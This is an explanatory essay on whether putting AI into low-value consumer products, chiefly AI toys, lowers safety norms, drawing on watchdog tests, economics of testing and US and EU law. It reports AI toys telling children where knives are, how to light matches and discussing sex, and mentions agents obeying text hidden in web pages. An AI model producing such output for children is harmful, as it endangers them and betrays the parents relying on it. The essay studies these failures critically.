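# Safety norms and the spread of AI into low-value consumer products

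## What does it mean to say that AI in every product lowers safety norms?

Companies have built artificial intelligence into many everyday products, from toys and gadgets to web browsers and phone apps. One is the GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy that talks with children through a chatbot. In 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), an American consumer advocacy group, tested the panda. The chatbot gave the researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives around the house and explained how to light a match, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

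A faulty AI panda is a problem for the families who bought it. The wider worry is that companies that put AI into everything, including products that hardly benefit from it, may get used to releasing AI after little testing. Buyers may also get used to AI that acts without anyone checking it. And people who have read about many ridiculous AI products may have little patience left for warnings about serious dangers.

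In December 2026, R.J. Cross, who directs PIRG's campaign on life online, said, "We are rushing to stick AI in everything." *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) quotes her as adding that this may sometimes make sense, but not with children. Cross was talking about haste and about AI in the wrong places. Whether safety standards are falling is a separate question, since companies can rush without lowering them.

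### Low value, and who decides

A low-value consumer product is an everyday product whose AI feature adds little benefit for the buyer. The product's price doesn't matter, so the category can include an expensive robot and exclude a cheap translation app.

"Little benefit" is a judgement, and buyers may dispute it. Critics of AI toys have a reasonable case. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", which AI toys often break by supplying conversation that the child used to invent. Many parents seem to agree. In a poll by Common Sense Media (2026), which rates media and technology for families, 56% explicitly did not want AI toys to serve as companions, but 22% did. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) includes the view that such companions could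 be "transformative" for non-verbal children, so a toy that is a gimmick for one child might really help another.

Research does not settle the matter either. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) found that companies sell millions of these toys as educational companions, although there is almost no research on how they affect young children's neurodevelopment. Many products are best described as being of unproven value.

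A product's usefulness also doesn't determine whether it is safe or was tested before sale. If useful and useless AI products turn out to be tested equally poorly, then low value doesn't explain the poor testing, and the problem lies with AI products in general.

### What counts as a safety norm

A safety norm is what people in an industry do or expect, before and after releasing a product, to prevent harm. It may be a law or only a custom, and it takes three forms.

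Written rules are the easiest to observe. They include statutes and the conditions that a shop sets for its suppliers. Walmart, for example, told Giella that it blocks AI-powered toys marketed to children if they do not meet its certification requirements. Some written rules apply after the sale. A recall is the withdrawal or repair of a product already sold, either ordered by a regulator or agreed between the regulator and the seller. A voluntary withdrawal is one that the seller makes on its own. Tangermann (2026) reported in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to a voluntary withdrawal in November 2026, when NBC News told them that a talking plush cat had described massacres and gang rape to its testers.

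Routine practice inside firms is much harder to see. Outsiders seldom know how many hours someone spends talking to the bear before it ships, or whether that person can stop the launch. Without that information, they can't measure whether safety practices have declined. The children's advocacy group Fairplay publicised a letter asking toy makers to disclose their "safety testing regimes" (*100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*). The request suggests that the signatories knew little about how the toys were tested.

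Lower safety norms can also mean lower public expectations, but "expect" can mean either "predict" or "demand". Common Sense Media found that nearly three in four parents were concerned that an AI toy might say something inappropriate, untrue or unsafe. Those parents predict trouble, but they may still demand that it not happen. Public expectations erode in the sense that matters here when people demand less because they predict trouble, and so come to accept misbehaving products as normal. A poll about worry cannot measure that change.

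One of these forms can strengthen while another weakens. A legislature may tighten the law in the same year that firms cut their testing, so anyone who claims that "norms" are falling has to specify which form they mean.

### How a model gets into a panda

A toy company does not need to build its own AI. A model developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trains a general-purpose AI model and sells access to it through an API, which lets other companies run the model inside their products. A toy maker buys this access and writes instructions that make the model talk like a friendly animal. A retailer then sells the toy to a family. Cross told Giella that when a child speaks, the toy may send the conversation to its manufacturer, probably on to the AI company behind the model, and possibly to other companies after that.

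Someone in this chain has to add guardrails, meaning instructions, filters or other measures to stop an AI product from giving harmful output or taking harmful action. Someone also has to test them, and each party could do part of that work.

A model developer can test its model before anyone builds on it, ask customers what they plan to make, and monitor how they use it. Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* describes how PIRG researchers signed up for developer access with five companies to see what they would be asked. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for just basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors. They then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes. OpenAI responded that its rules apply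 to every developer, that it runs automatic classifiers to help protect minors, and that it acts against violators. It had cut off the maker of Kumma, a teddy bear that talked to PIRG's testers about sex. But such action comes after the product is sold, and in Kumma's case it followed a public scandal.

AI developers place most of the responsibility with the product maker. Anthropic tells organisations that serve minors that they are "best situated" to understand how their users will behave, and says it will audit them periodically. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) uses nearly the same phrase, "best positioned". This makes sense because only the toy maker knows that the customer is three years old. But OpenAI also concedes there that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, because the work takes deep knowledge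 of both AI and the subject. A small toy company may know very little about the model, even if it knows its customers very well.

The product maker is also the first party that can test the finished product, and how thoroughly it tests matters. In PIRG's trials, the filters on the panda and on a talking bunny from Alilo became less reliable as conversations went on, so five minutes of polite chat could have missed the problem.

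Retailers can ask for proof of safety testing before they list a product, but often none is visible. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reported at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing, though some makers may have tested their toys without publishing the results. If the retailer doesn't check, only the user is left to notice a problem, and small children are poorly placed to do so. Rachel Franz of Fairplay called it "ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm here", in a statement quoted in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). Campaigners and journalists have done much of the published testing, on toys already in the shops.

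The same chain delivers AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending email or buying goods. When a guardrail fails, an agent can make a payment it shouldn't, not just produce a bad sentence as a chatbot would.

### Three claims, and what would test them

"AI in every product lowers safety norms" bundles together three claims that could be true or false independently.

One version of the claim is that the push to put AI into ordinary products leads companies to test less than they did before. Good evidence would be a company that shortened its testing, or dropped a test, between two comparable launches, ideally with some record that the consumer launch was the reason. It would count against the claim if testing had stayed the same or grown longer, or if the careless firms had always been careless, since a toy maker that never tested its chatbot has not reduced its testing.

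Another claim is that people who let an agent handle trivial chores unchecked, and come to no harm, may stop checking it on chores that matter. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this general process normalization of deviance, in which a known departure from safe practice comes to seem acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong. Less checking is not enough to establish the claim, because it is sensible to check an agent less if it makes half as many mistakes as last year. The claim needs evidence that checking declines faster than errors do, or that people stop checking despite a known weakness such as prompt injection, where an agent obeys text hidden in a web page or email. It would lose support if users approved shopping lists without checking them but still checked every bank transfer.

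The last claim, about attention, is the most speculative. It holds that a stream of silly failures tires the public, so that people respond with indifference to warnings about grave risks from AI. An experiment could test this by showing one group stories about foul-mouthed toys and another group something neutral, then measuring how seriously each takes a warning about a severe risk. Lower concern in the first group would support the claim, while equal or higher concern would count against it. Higher concern is quite possible, because a vivid small failure may make an abstract danger believable.

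### A lowered standard and a missing one

There are two rival readings of the same bad products. According to one of them, there was no standard to lower.

PIRG's history of toy testing gives this reading some support. Its fortieth annual toy report, *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), said that toys overall are much safer than in past decades, when the biggest dangers were choking and lead, and listed chatbots among the new problems. The old standards covered a toy's materials and whether a child could choke on its parts. A toy that can produce new sentences on any subject presents a different hazard, and Tangermann wrote in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (December 2026) that no rules yet required guardrails on what it talks about. Public Citizen's *AI is not a Toy* describes the field as having "virtually no regulatory oversight". That somewhat overstates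 the problem, since children's privacy law applies to these products and Anthropic's guidelines remind developers to obey it, but rules on the content of conversations do seem to be missing.

The remedy depends on whether a safety standard fell or never existed. If it fell, somebody should find the pressure that lowered it. If it never existed, somebody has to write it, and talk of decline only leads people to look for an earlier, better standard that wasn't there.

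Some cases fall in between. Parents see an AI toy panda on a shelf and assume that it passed a toy's safety tests. It may have passed tests that covered the stitching but not the AI. No rule has become laxer, but parents can now infer less about a product's safety from the word "toy". Steve Padilla, the California state senator behind the state's AI toy law, made a similar argument when he said that parents rely on consumer safety laws and that the same standards should apply to the technology inside toys.

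Age limits come closer to being a standard that drops. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic sets the minimum at 18. Landymore reports that these limits seemingly lapse once another company puts the model in its product, and OpenAI still lets several toy makers use its models. A weaker standard then applies to much the same technology when it is in a toy. This is a difference between products rather than a decline over time, but identifying it doesn't require guessing what standards were in the past.

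The other rival reading is that small public failures *raise* standards. Several events in the autumn of 2026 support it. California enacted a four-year moratorium on certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16, and New York enacted a five-year one on toys intended for children of 12 and younger, both taking effect in early 2027. On November 23, when more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon to stop selling such toys, the company replied that third-party sellers must comply with the law. By December 3 it had removed many of the toys, and it told Giella that brands selling AI toys must have prior approval and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. A ban is a crude standard, and Franz noted that some toys had slipped through and that eBay had not followed. Still, embarrassing failures in a few cheap products seem to have prompted two legislatures and the largest online shop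 in America to act. It isn't obvious that people worn out by trivial failures would respond this way, at least where their own children are concerned.

### Why a list of bad products proves little

The length of a list of awful AI products doesn't show whether safety norms have fallen, because the list can grow even as products become safer on average. Suppose that a thousand AI products are on sale and one in fifty is dangerous, so a critic can list 20. A few years later, ten thousand are on sale and one in a hundred is dangerous. The critic can now list 100, even though the average product is half as likely to be dangerous.

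The same problem affects counts of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system reportedly caused or nearly caused harm (databases differ on the exact definition). In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note that a raw count mixes at least three quantities: how much people use the systems, how often each use does harm, and how readily people report it. Only the second measures safety, so they estimate use and harm separately for two periods and compare the trends. If use grows faster than harm, they call the situation "mitigating", even though total harm may still be rising. They tried the method on conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. One public database held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but three of the twelve were reports of safety tests, in which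 people were deliberately looking for this behaviour.

A fair test of whether standards have fallen therefore needs to compare either the same product or company at two dates, or low-value AI products with more useful ones under the same test. Comparisons over time can still mislead, because the testers may have become better at provoking failures. PIRG has made a very small comparison over time by testing several toys more than once. In 2025 both the Kumma bear and the Alilo bunny talked about sex. In 2026 the bear cut such conversations off, but the bunny did not. Giella reports that the Miko 3, a talking robot for children, was less likely than in earlier tests to protest when the researchers ended a conversation.

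## Why would a company add AI to a product that gains little from it, and test it lightly?

PIRG's researchers discovered that the Kumma bear would talk about sex simply by chatting with it, and its maker could have done the same before selling it. Companies may skip such testing out of carelessness, but skipping it can also make commercial sense. Adding a chatbot is cheap and may pay off even if buyers hardly want it, while testing one properly is expensive and much of the benefit goes to people other than the company.

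### What the company gets out of it

One reason is to attract investment. Start-ups that mention AI attract 15 to 50% more investment than those that don't, according to a second-hand figure in Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's *AI-washing* (2025). The figure doesn't prove that mentioning AI attracts the money, since start-ups that do so may differ in other ways. But a founder who believes it does has a reason to add AI even to a product that gains little from it.

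Another reason is fear of falling behind. If four of the five toothbrushes on a shelf advertise AI, the maker of the fifth may worry about looking old-fashioned, even if it doubts that anybody needs an AI toothbrush. The company could lose much more by leaving out a feature that becomes popular than by adding a useless one. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla also mention pressure to fit in with a sector, but as a reason consumers might give for why companies exaggerate their use of AI. They note that few studies have examined why companies do this, so this explanation rests more on plausibility than on evidence from inside firms.

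Developer access to AI models has made it easy to add AI to a product, as PIRG's quickly built imitation teddy bears suggest, though a product fit for sale takes longer. Some companies do even less. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (Von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) describes computer mice marketed as AI products that merely have a button that opens a chatbot.

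A company may also want data. A talking product can record what its owner says, and the company might use the recordings to improve the product or learn about its customers. It is hard to tell how often this drives the decision to add AI, because collecting speech doesn't show that the maker wanted the data. A toy whose model runs on a remote server has to send the child's words there to answer.

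An AI label can also be valuable to a company without any AI behind it. Von Felten and colleagues had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. They falsely told the students that predictive AI was steadying the cursor in one round, and that a sensor on the hand was adjusting it to their heart rate and sweat in another. The students expected to do better with the supposed AI, but they were no faster or more accurate, and they didn't find the mouse easier to use. The study was small and most of the students were technical, so we can't infer from it how shoppers in general behave, but it does show how a company could raise expectations without improving the product.

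Companies may not suffer much for such exaggeration either. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla asked 401 Americans to judge a fictional health insurer. People thought worse of the insurer when it secretly used AI and denied it than when it truthfully said it used none. But they didn't think worse of it when it falsely claimed to use AI than when it made that claim truthfully. Buyers of a disappointing gadget might be less forgiving, since they would have paid for AI they didn't get.

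### How much buyers want it

An "AI" label can put buyers off. In 2024 Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu published experiments with more than 1,000 American adults. In one, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that differed only in whether they included the words "artificial intelligence". The group that saw those words was less likely to say it would buy the television. The researchers found the same effect across eight categories of products and services, and it was stronger for risky purchases such as medical devices, according to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024). They attributed the effect to lower emotional trust. Gursoy told Fortune (2024) that brands had largely overestimated how much consumers trust AI.

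That result may already be dated. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combines 440 experimental results from 76,142 people over two decades. On average, people responded somewhat worse to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from the AI group and one from the comparison group, the first would respond less favourably about 56% of the time. The aversion shrank towards zero in the most recent years and was smaller in more realistic experiments. But it was largest for robots and other AI with a body, so products like a talking panda may still put people off.

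Buyers' reactions also depend on what the AI is for. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 396 people considered companies that gave moral compliance work to either an AI or a human. They were more willing to buy from the companies that used AI, with average ratings of 5.14 against 4.64 for products with little moral risk, and 4.86 against 4.48 for those with more. So the mention of AI doesn't always put buyers off, though people who welcome it in compliance work may still not want it in a product such as a toaster.

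Experiments on intentions don't show what people do with the features once they have them. Surveys come a little closer, and they suggest mild interest more often than strong demand. The market research firm Circana found that 86% of American adults knew about AI in devices. Of those, 65% wanted it in at least one type of device and 35% did not want it at all (*Most Consumers Are Aware of AI, but One-Third Don’t Want It*, 2026). Interest reached 82% among people aged 18 to 24. Nearly two-thirds of those who didn't want it said their devices already did what they needed, and 59% had privacy concerns. Circana's analyst called AI "more of a nice-to-have feature" than a main reason to buy.

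Few people want to pay for AI features. In a 2025 survey by the technology site CNET, 3% of smartphone owners were willing to pay extra for them and 11% would upgrade their phone to get them, according to EMARKETER's *Interest in on-device AI continues to decline, consumers aren’t willing to pay*. A YouGov survey found that 71% of American adults wouldn't pay extra for an AI assistant, and that 31% would drop a product if they couldn't switch its assistant off. EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* presents the 71% as a sign of growing resistance, because only 45% had refused to pay in an earlier survey. But the earlier survey asked about smartphone features, so the increase may just reflect the different question.

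Consumer interest in AI varies by country and product. IANS's *68 pc consumers prioritise AI features while buying smartphones* (2026), a report from New Delhi, describes a survey in which a quarter of buyers put AI first when choosing between phones of similar price, and 57% said they understood and actively used AI features. A five-country survey from July 2025, described by the German trade body gfu, found that people saw a use for AI in taking better photos and saving energy at home, but often not in laptops and televisions. People also use AI tools they choose themselves. In February 2026, 68% of respondents to a survey reported in McKinsey's *Shopping gets an AI assist* said they used at least one AI tool, but someone who uses a chatbot every day may not want one in a washing machine.

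Sales figures don't reliably measure how much people value these features, because buyers often can't get the product without them. A British survey covered in *You can stop using AI* (Vargas, 2026) found that people were deliberately limiting their use of AI, but most thought it was difficult or impossible to avoid. A company can therefore sell many AI televisions to people who only wanted a television. EMARKETER's *Consumers unwilling to pay for AI features* suggests that, in the short term, AI in phones may be more brand marketing than a source of revenue.

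If buyers won't pay more for the chatbot, the cost of safety testing has to come out of the profit on the toy. A marketing feature also provides much of its sales benefit just by being printed on the box, whether or not it works well.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a firm plans to sell 20,000 talking toys. Without proper testing, one toy in 1,000 will fail seriously, for example by persuading a child to do something dangerous. Testing costs $150,000 and cuts that rate to one in 10,000. Each serious failure costs the firm $2,000 in refunds, complaints and lost sales. The total cost of each failure to everybody, including the firm and the injured family, is $20,000.

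| | Without testing | With testing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Serious failures | 20 | 2 |
| Cost of testing | $0 | $150,000 |
| Cost of failures to the firm | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| **Total for the firm** | **$40,000** | **$154,000** |
| Cost of failures to everybody | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| **Total for everybody** | **$400,000** | **$190,000** |

Testing costs the firm $150,000 and prevents 18 failures, which saves it only $36,000, so the firm loses money by testing. But preventing those failures is worth $360,000 to society, which would come out $210,000 ahead if the firm tested. A firm that considers only its own money can therefore make the wrong choice without being wicked or even careless.

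The number of units matters because the firm pays $150,000 for testing whether it sells a hundred toys or a million. Testing saves the firm an average of $1.80 per toy, so it pays off only above about 83,000 units. It saves society $18 per toy, so for society it is worthwhile above about 8,300 units. A firm that sells between 8,300 and 83,000 toys will therefore skip a test that would be worthwhile for society. Below 8,300 units, the test costs more than it saves society, so even a public-spirited firm would skip it and look for a cheaper one.

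Sharing the cost would help. If 25 makers of this size used the same model and split the bill, each would pay $6,000 to save $36,000. Even with five makers, each would pay $30,000 and still come out ahead. But a shared test covers only what the toys have in common. It could show that the underlying model gives dangerous advice, but not that one company's instructions make its talking pirate bring up knives unusually often.

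Cheap developer access lowers the cost of building a talking toy more than it lowers the cost of testing one. Small firms that could never have developed their own AI can now enter the market, but they have the fewest units over which to spread the cost of testing. Average testing per product could then fall because of who is making AI products, even if no company tests less than it did before.

### Why the firm bears so little of the harm

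The example depends on the firm bearing only a tenth of the cost of each failure. In an ideal market the firm would bear all of it, because buyers would pay more for safer toys and injured families would recover their losses. Two classic economics papers explain why neither may happen.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, considers buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones. The paper's main example is used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at exactly its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times as much. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of the better remaining cars stop selling too, and the average car is then worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. This continues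 until nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

Safety in a talking toy is hidden in much the same way. A parent in a shop can't see whether anybody spent a month trying to make the toy talk about knives. A firm that spends $150,000 on testing therefore struggles to charge more than a firm that spends nothing. As Akerlof explains, good quality mostly benefits sellers as a group, by improving their shared reputation, and each seller gets only a little of that benefit.

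The comparison isn't perfect, since the market for AI toys has not collapsed. One possible reason is that buyers in Akerlof's model suspect a lemon and lower their offers, whereas parents may assume that any toy in a shop is safe. In that case, a maker's sales don't depend on whether it tests its toys. Akerlof's sellers also know which cars are bad, while a toy maker that hasn't tested its chatbot may believe it is fine.

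Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a firm "judgment proof" if it doesn't have enough money to pay what a court orders for the harm it caused. A firm that has $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm can lose only the $30,000, so it will treat the accident as a $30,000 one.

Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, *L* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p(x)L*. If *y* is less than *L*, a firm that is indifferent to risk, has no insurance and must pay whenever it causes harm will instead minimize *x* + *p(x)y*. It therefore spends too little on care, and Shavell shows that below some level of assets it spends nothing.

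In the invented example, suppose courts made the firm pay the full $20,000 for every failure, but the firm had only $40,000. Two failures would take all its money, so twenty would cost it no more. Even a free test would save it money only if it got lucky and had fewer failures than expected. Higher damages wouldn't change that, because the firm has no more money to lose.

### What competition adds

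None of this depends on competition, since the firm in the example would skip the test even if it made the only talking toy. Competition can add a separate pressure. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, analyse this pressure on companies that develop AI systems.

They argue that the usual reasons for making safe products (customers, liability and regulation) are all weaker for AI. Customers, and often the developer, can't judge how safe a complex model is. The harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and regulators may lack the technical knowledge to write good rules.

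Suppose the companies are also in a race where coming first is worth more than coming second. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its chances of winning rise and its rivals' chances fall, which gives the rivals a reason to cut their own safety work. Once every company has done so, they may be in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. All of them would have preferred that everyone stay careful.

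A company's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Let *q* be the chance that a rival stays careful. Let *a* be the value to the company if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both do. The company should stay careful if

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* > *qc* + (1 − *q*)*d*.

From this, Askell and colleagues derive five ways to make cooperation more likely. Companies can trust each other more, which raises *q*. They can gain more from being careful together, lose less from being careful alone, gain less from cheating, or suffer more when everybody cuts corners. Regulators, for example, can lower *c* by fining a company that cheats.

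The argument holds only if moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, several companies are competing to stay ahead, and there is no settled leader. Askell and colleagues admit that the first condition may not hold, since a later company can learn from the pioneer's mistakes and free-ride on its research. They present their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast. They also ask why drug companies, which have plenty to gain from speed, don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make those companies bear more of the cost of unsafe drugs.

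The argument applies only partly to toys and gadgets. A toy maker might well skip a test to get its product into shops before Christmas, and its competitors might follow. But the makers have a collective problem only if they would prefer that everyone be careful. A seller that is happy with an untested product gains nothing from a promise of mutual restraint, so only outside pressure will help.

Racing and the simple economics of testing also imply different changes in testing over time. If racing is to blame, standards should have fallen, with testing shrinking as rivals got closer and a company's old launches looking more careful than its new ones. If fixed costs and hidden quality are to blame, small makers would have tested lightly from the start.

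### What pushes the other way

The test costs the firm in the example $150,000 and saves it $36,000, so the firm will test if skipping the test would cost it another $114,000. Several things could add that much to the cost of skipping it.

Brand reputation can discourage light testing. Akerlof points out that a brand name lets customers retaliate by no longer buying it. If one talking bear from a famous toy company gives advice about matches, sales of all the company's dolls and board games could suffer, which could easily cost it more than $114,000. The threat is much weaker for an unknown seller that can close its online shop and open another under a new name. It is also weak when failures are rare and private. With 20 failures among 20,000 toys, 999 families in 1,000 will have no complaint and may leave excellent reviews.

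Retailers can demand proof of testing before they stock a product, which parents can't do. They have reputations to protect, and they deal with the same suppliers repeatedly. If a retailer sold all 20,000 toys, its threat to refuse them would be enough to make the maker test them, as long as the maker earned more than $5.70 on each. But the threat only works if the maker can't easily sell elsewhere, and if the required tests cover what the toy says as well as physical hazards, such as eyes that come off. Retailers may also wait for a scandal before they act. Amazon tightened its requirements only after public pressure.

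Insurers could check the maker's work too. If an insurer can see how carefully a firm tests, it can charge careful firms less, and Shavell shows that a fully insured firm will then take the right amount of care. Insurance makes things worse when the insurer can't see this, because the firm no longer pays for the harm its carelessness causes. It is harder for an insurer to judge whether a firm tested its chatbot well than to confirm that a factory has sprinklers, and an update to the model could make last year's test out of date.

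The firms that most need this supervision are also the least likely to buy insurance. In Shavell's smaller example, a firm with $30,000 that insured itself against $100,000 of liability would spend seven-tenths of its premium covering losses it would never have paid. A government could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this can keep some firms with few assets out of the market when it would be better to let them in. It also weakens a firm's incentive to be careful if insurers can't observe how careful the firm is.

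Lawsuits work best against companies with money, so large retailers and model developers have more to fear from them than a small toy maker does. A family must also notice the harm and trace it to the product, which is easier with a burn than with months of bad advice. A negligence rule rewards careful testing more than a rule that makes firms pay for all the harm they cause. Under the latter, testing only makes payment less likely, while under negligence a firm that took proper care owes nothing. Shavell finds that even some firms that couldn't pay for all the harm will take proper care under a negligence rule. But to apply that rule to a talking toy, a court has to decide what proper testing would have been.

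## What testing must an AI consumer product pass before it is sold?

A court deciding how carefully a firm should have tested its talking toy would probably start with the tests the law already requires. American and European law set many requirements for a toy's seams, paint and batteries before it can be sold, but as of December 2026 neither requires a test of what the toy says.

### What American toy testing covers

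The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for hazards in most household goods, doesn't approve products before sale. It writes some safety rules, investigates hazards and arranges recalls. No federal safety rule requires manufacturers to have an ordinary table lamp tested by a laboratory, though many retailers ask for a private safety certificate.

Children's products are the main exception. According to CPSC's *Third Party Testing*, an outside laboratory from the agency's accepted list must test every children's product against the safety rules that apply to it. The list has more than 600 laboratories worldwide. The manufacturer or importer then signs a certificate that the product complies, and it can go on sale without anyone at the agency seeing it.

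For toys, the main rule is ASTM F963, a standard written by industry, consumer groups and technical experts, which Congress made mandatory in 2008. CPSC's guide to it lists 41 groups of requirements, and every hazard it describes is physical, chemical or bacterial. For example, a stuffed toy's seams must not rip during testing, and any small loose magnets must be weak. The section on sound-producing toys is the most relevant to chatbots, but it is meant to prevent hearing damage, so laboratories test how loud a talking toy is and not what it says.

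Some toys do not need all of these outside tests. CPSC's *ASTM F 963 Chart* notes that registered small-batch manufacturers may rely on other evidence, such as in-house testing, for much of the standard, though they still need an accepted laboratory to test for lead in paint and for small parts. The standard covers toys for children under 14, but only products intended mainly for children of 12 or younger need outside testing. A company that prints "13+" on the box could satisfy a model developer's age limit and also claim that its toy is exempt from outside testing. That claim should fail if the toy is plainly for toddlers, since the rule depends on the intended user.

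### What happens when a seller learns of a hazard

Other duties begin once a company has reason to think its product is dangerous. According to CPSC's advice to businesses, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. This includes evidence of a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or a breach of a safety rule. A company that is truly unsure whether it must report may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days.

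The reporting duty can apply before anyone is hurt. If a manufacturer learns that its toy has been teaching children to light matches, it arguably has to report this even if no child has been burned. The law generally bars the agency from publishing these reports, so outsiders can't tell whether any AI toy company has ever filed one.

The agency can order a recall only through a formal legal process. It nearly always negotiates one instead, which is why NYPIRG's *Toyland Report 2025* (2025) describes virtually all recalls as voluntary. A company can avoid a long dispute by agreeing to a recall early, or it can refuse and make the agency prove its case.

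### Does the agency's authority reach speech?

CPSC has taken a narrow view of its powers over AI toys. Feldman (2026) told the toy industry in a speech, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, that CPSC "is not a content regulator". He argued that its mission has always been to prevent physical injury, and that it is neither equipped nor authorized to judge mental, emotional or psychological harm.

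Suppose a toy tells a child where the matches are and the child gets burned. The burn is a physical injury, but Feldman also excluded physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". One could reply that talking is how a talking toy operates. The manufacturer would answer that the child's decision to strike the match caused the burn. I know of no principle in the toy standard that settles this, because the standard was written with objects in mind.

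Staffing would limit a broader approach anyway. The agency has requested $135 million and 459 employees for fiscal 2027. According to a letter to the Senate from the National Consumers League (2026), that is 10% less money and 14% fewer people than in fiscal 2025. Most of the staff cut seems to have happened already, since Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026) reports that the request keeps staffing at 459. The administration also wants to move the agency's work into the Department of Health and Human Services.

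It has also been short of commissioners. Product Law Perspective (2026) reports that President Trump removed three commissioners and another resigned in August 2025, leaving Feldman as the only member of a commission designed for five. Two new members restored the three-person quorum on September 8, 2026.

Some of this does weaken American product safety. In August 2025 the agency also withdrew four proposed rules, on table saws, aerosol dusters and off-road vehicles. The National Consumers League says the rules would have saved hundreds of lives, while the agency said they failed to advance safety. But the rules had never taken effect and none concerned AI, so their withdrawal is poor evidence that chatbots in toys have lowered safety standards.

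### Deceptive claims and children's data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act even when no one is physically injured, because its mandate covers unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertises an AI teddy bear as safe for children and the bear talks about bondage, the advertisement may be illegal. After the Kumma scandal, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warned companies that regulators would compare safety claims with what the model does.

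The FTC has brought similar cases about other AI products. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes its actions against DoNotPay, which promoted a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human one, and Workado, which exaggerated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI writing. In March 2026 Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand asked the agency to investigate AI toys on the same basis. Their letter, which Duckworth's office published in *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), quotes sellers who promise "academic tutoring" and "a safe, gentle friend". The senators argued that the companies have little evidence for such claims.

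This gives companies a reason to test before they advertise, but also a reason to advertise more vaguely, because a claim that a toy is "fun to talk to" is much harder to disprove than a specific one.

Privacy law is more specific. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. The FTC used it against Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable robot toys, alleging that its app let a third party in China collect children's locations without consent. A federal court resolved the case by order, according to the Department of Justice's *Stipulated Court Order Resolves Allegations that Chinese Toy Maker Apitor Technology Co*.

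COPPA doesn't require an inspection before sale, and basic mistakes can reach customers. Senator Blackburn's office wrote to the robot maker Miko that it had apparently left thousands of its toy's spoken replies to children open to anyone on the internet. A fairly simple security check could have found the problem first.

The FTC has been cautious about going further. In June 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that a forthcoming study of companion chatbots would inform its enforcement. In July the agency proposed treating it as deception when a developer steers a model, without telling users, towards goals they don't expect. Techdirt objects that such steering is editing, which the First Amendment protects. A toy company that steers its bear away from talking about sex faces fairly little legal risk either way, since parents expect that.

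### The European rules and their dates

European Union law places a wider duty on manufacturers, but much of what matters most for AI toys has not yet taken effect.

| Law | When it applies | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | December 13, 2024 | A general duty to sell only safe consumer products |
| AI Act | In stages from February 2, 2025 | Bans, disclosure duties and, later, checks on high-risk systems |
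| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Liability for defective software, including AI |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting from September 11, 2026; main duties from December 11, 2027 | Security requirements for connected products |
| Toy Safety Regulation | August 1, 2030 | New toy rules that take in mental health |

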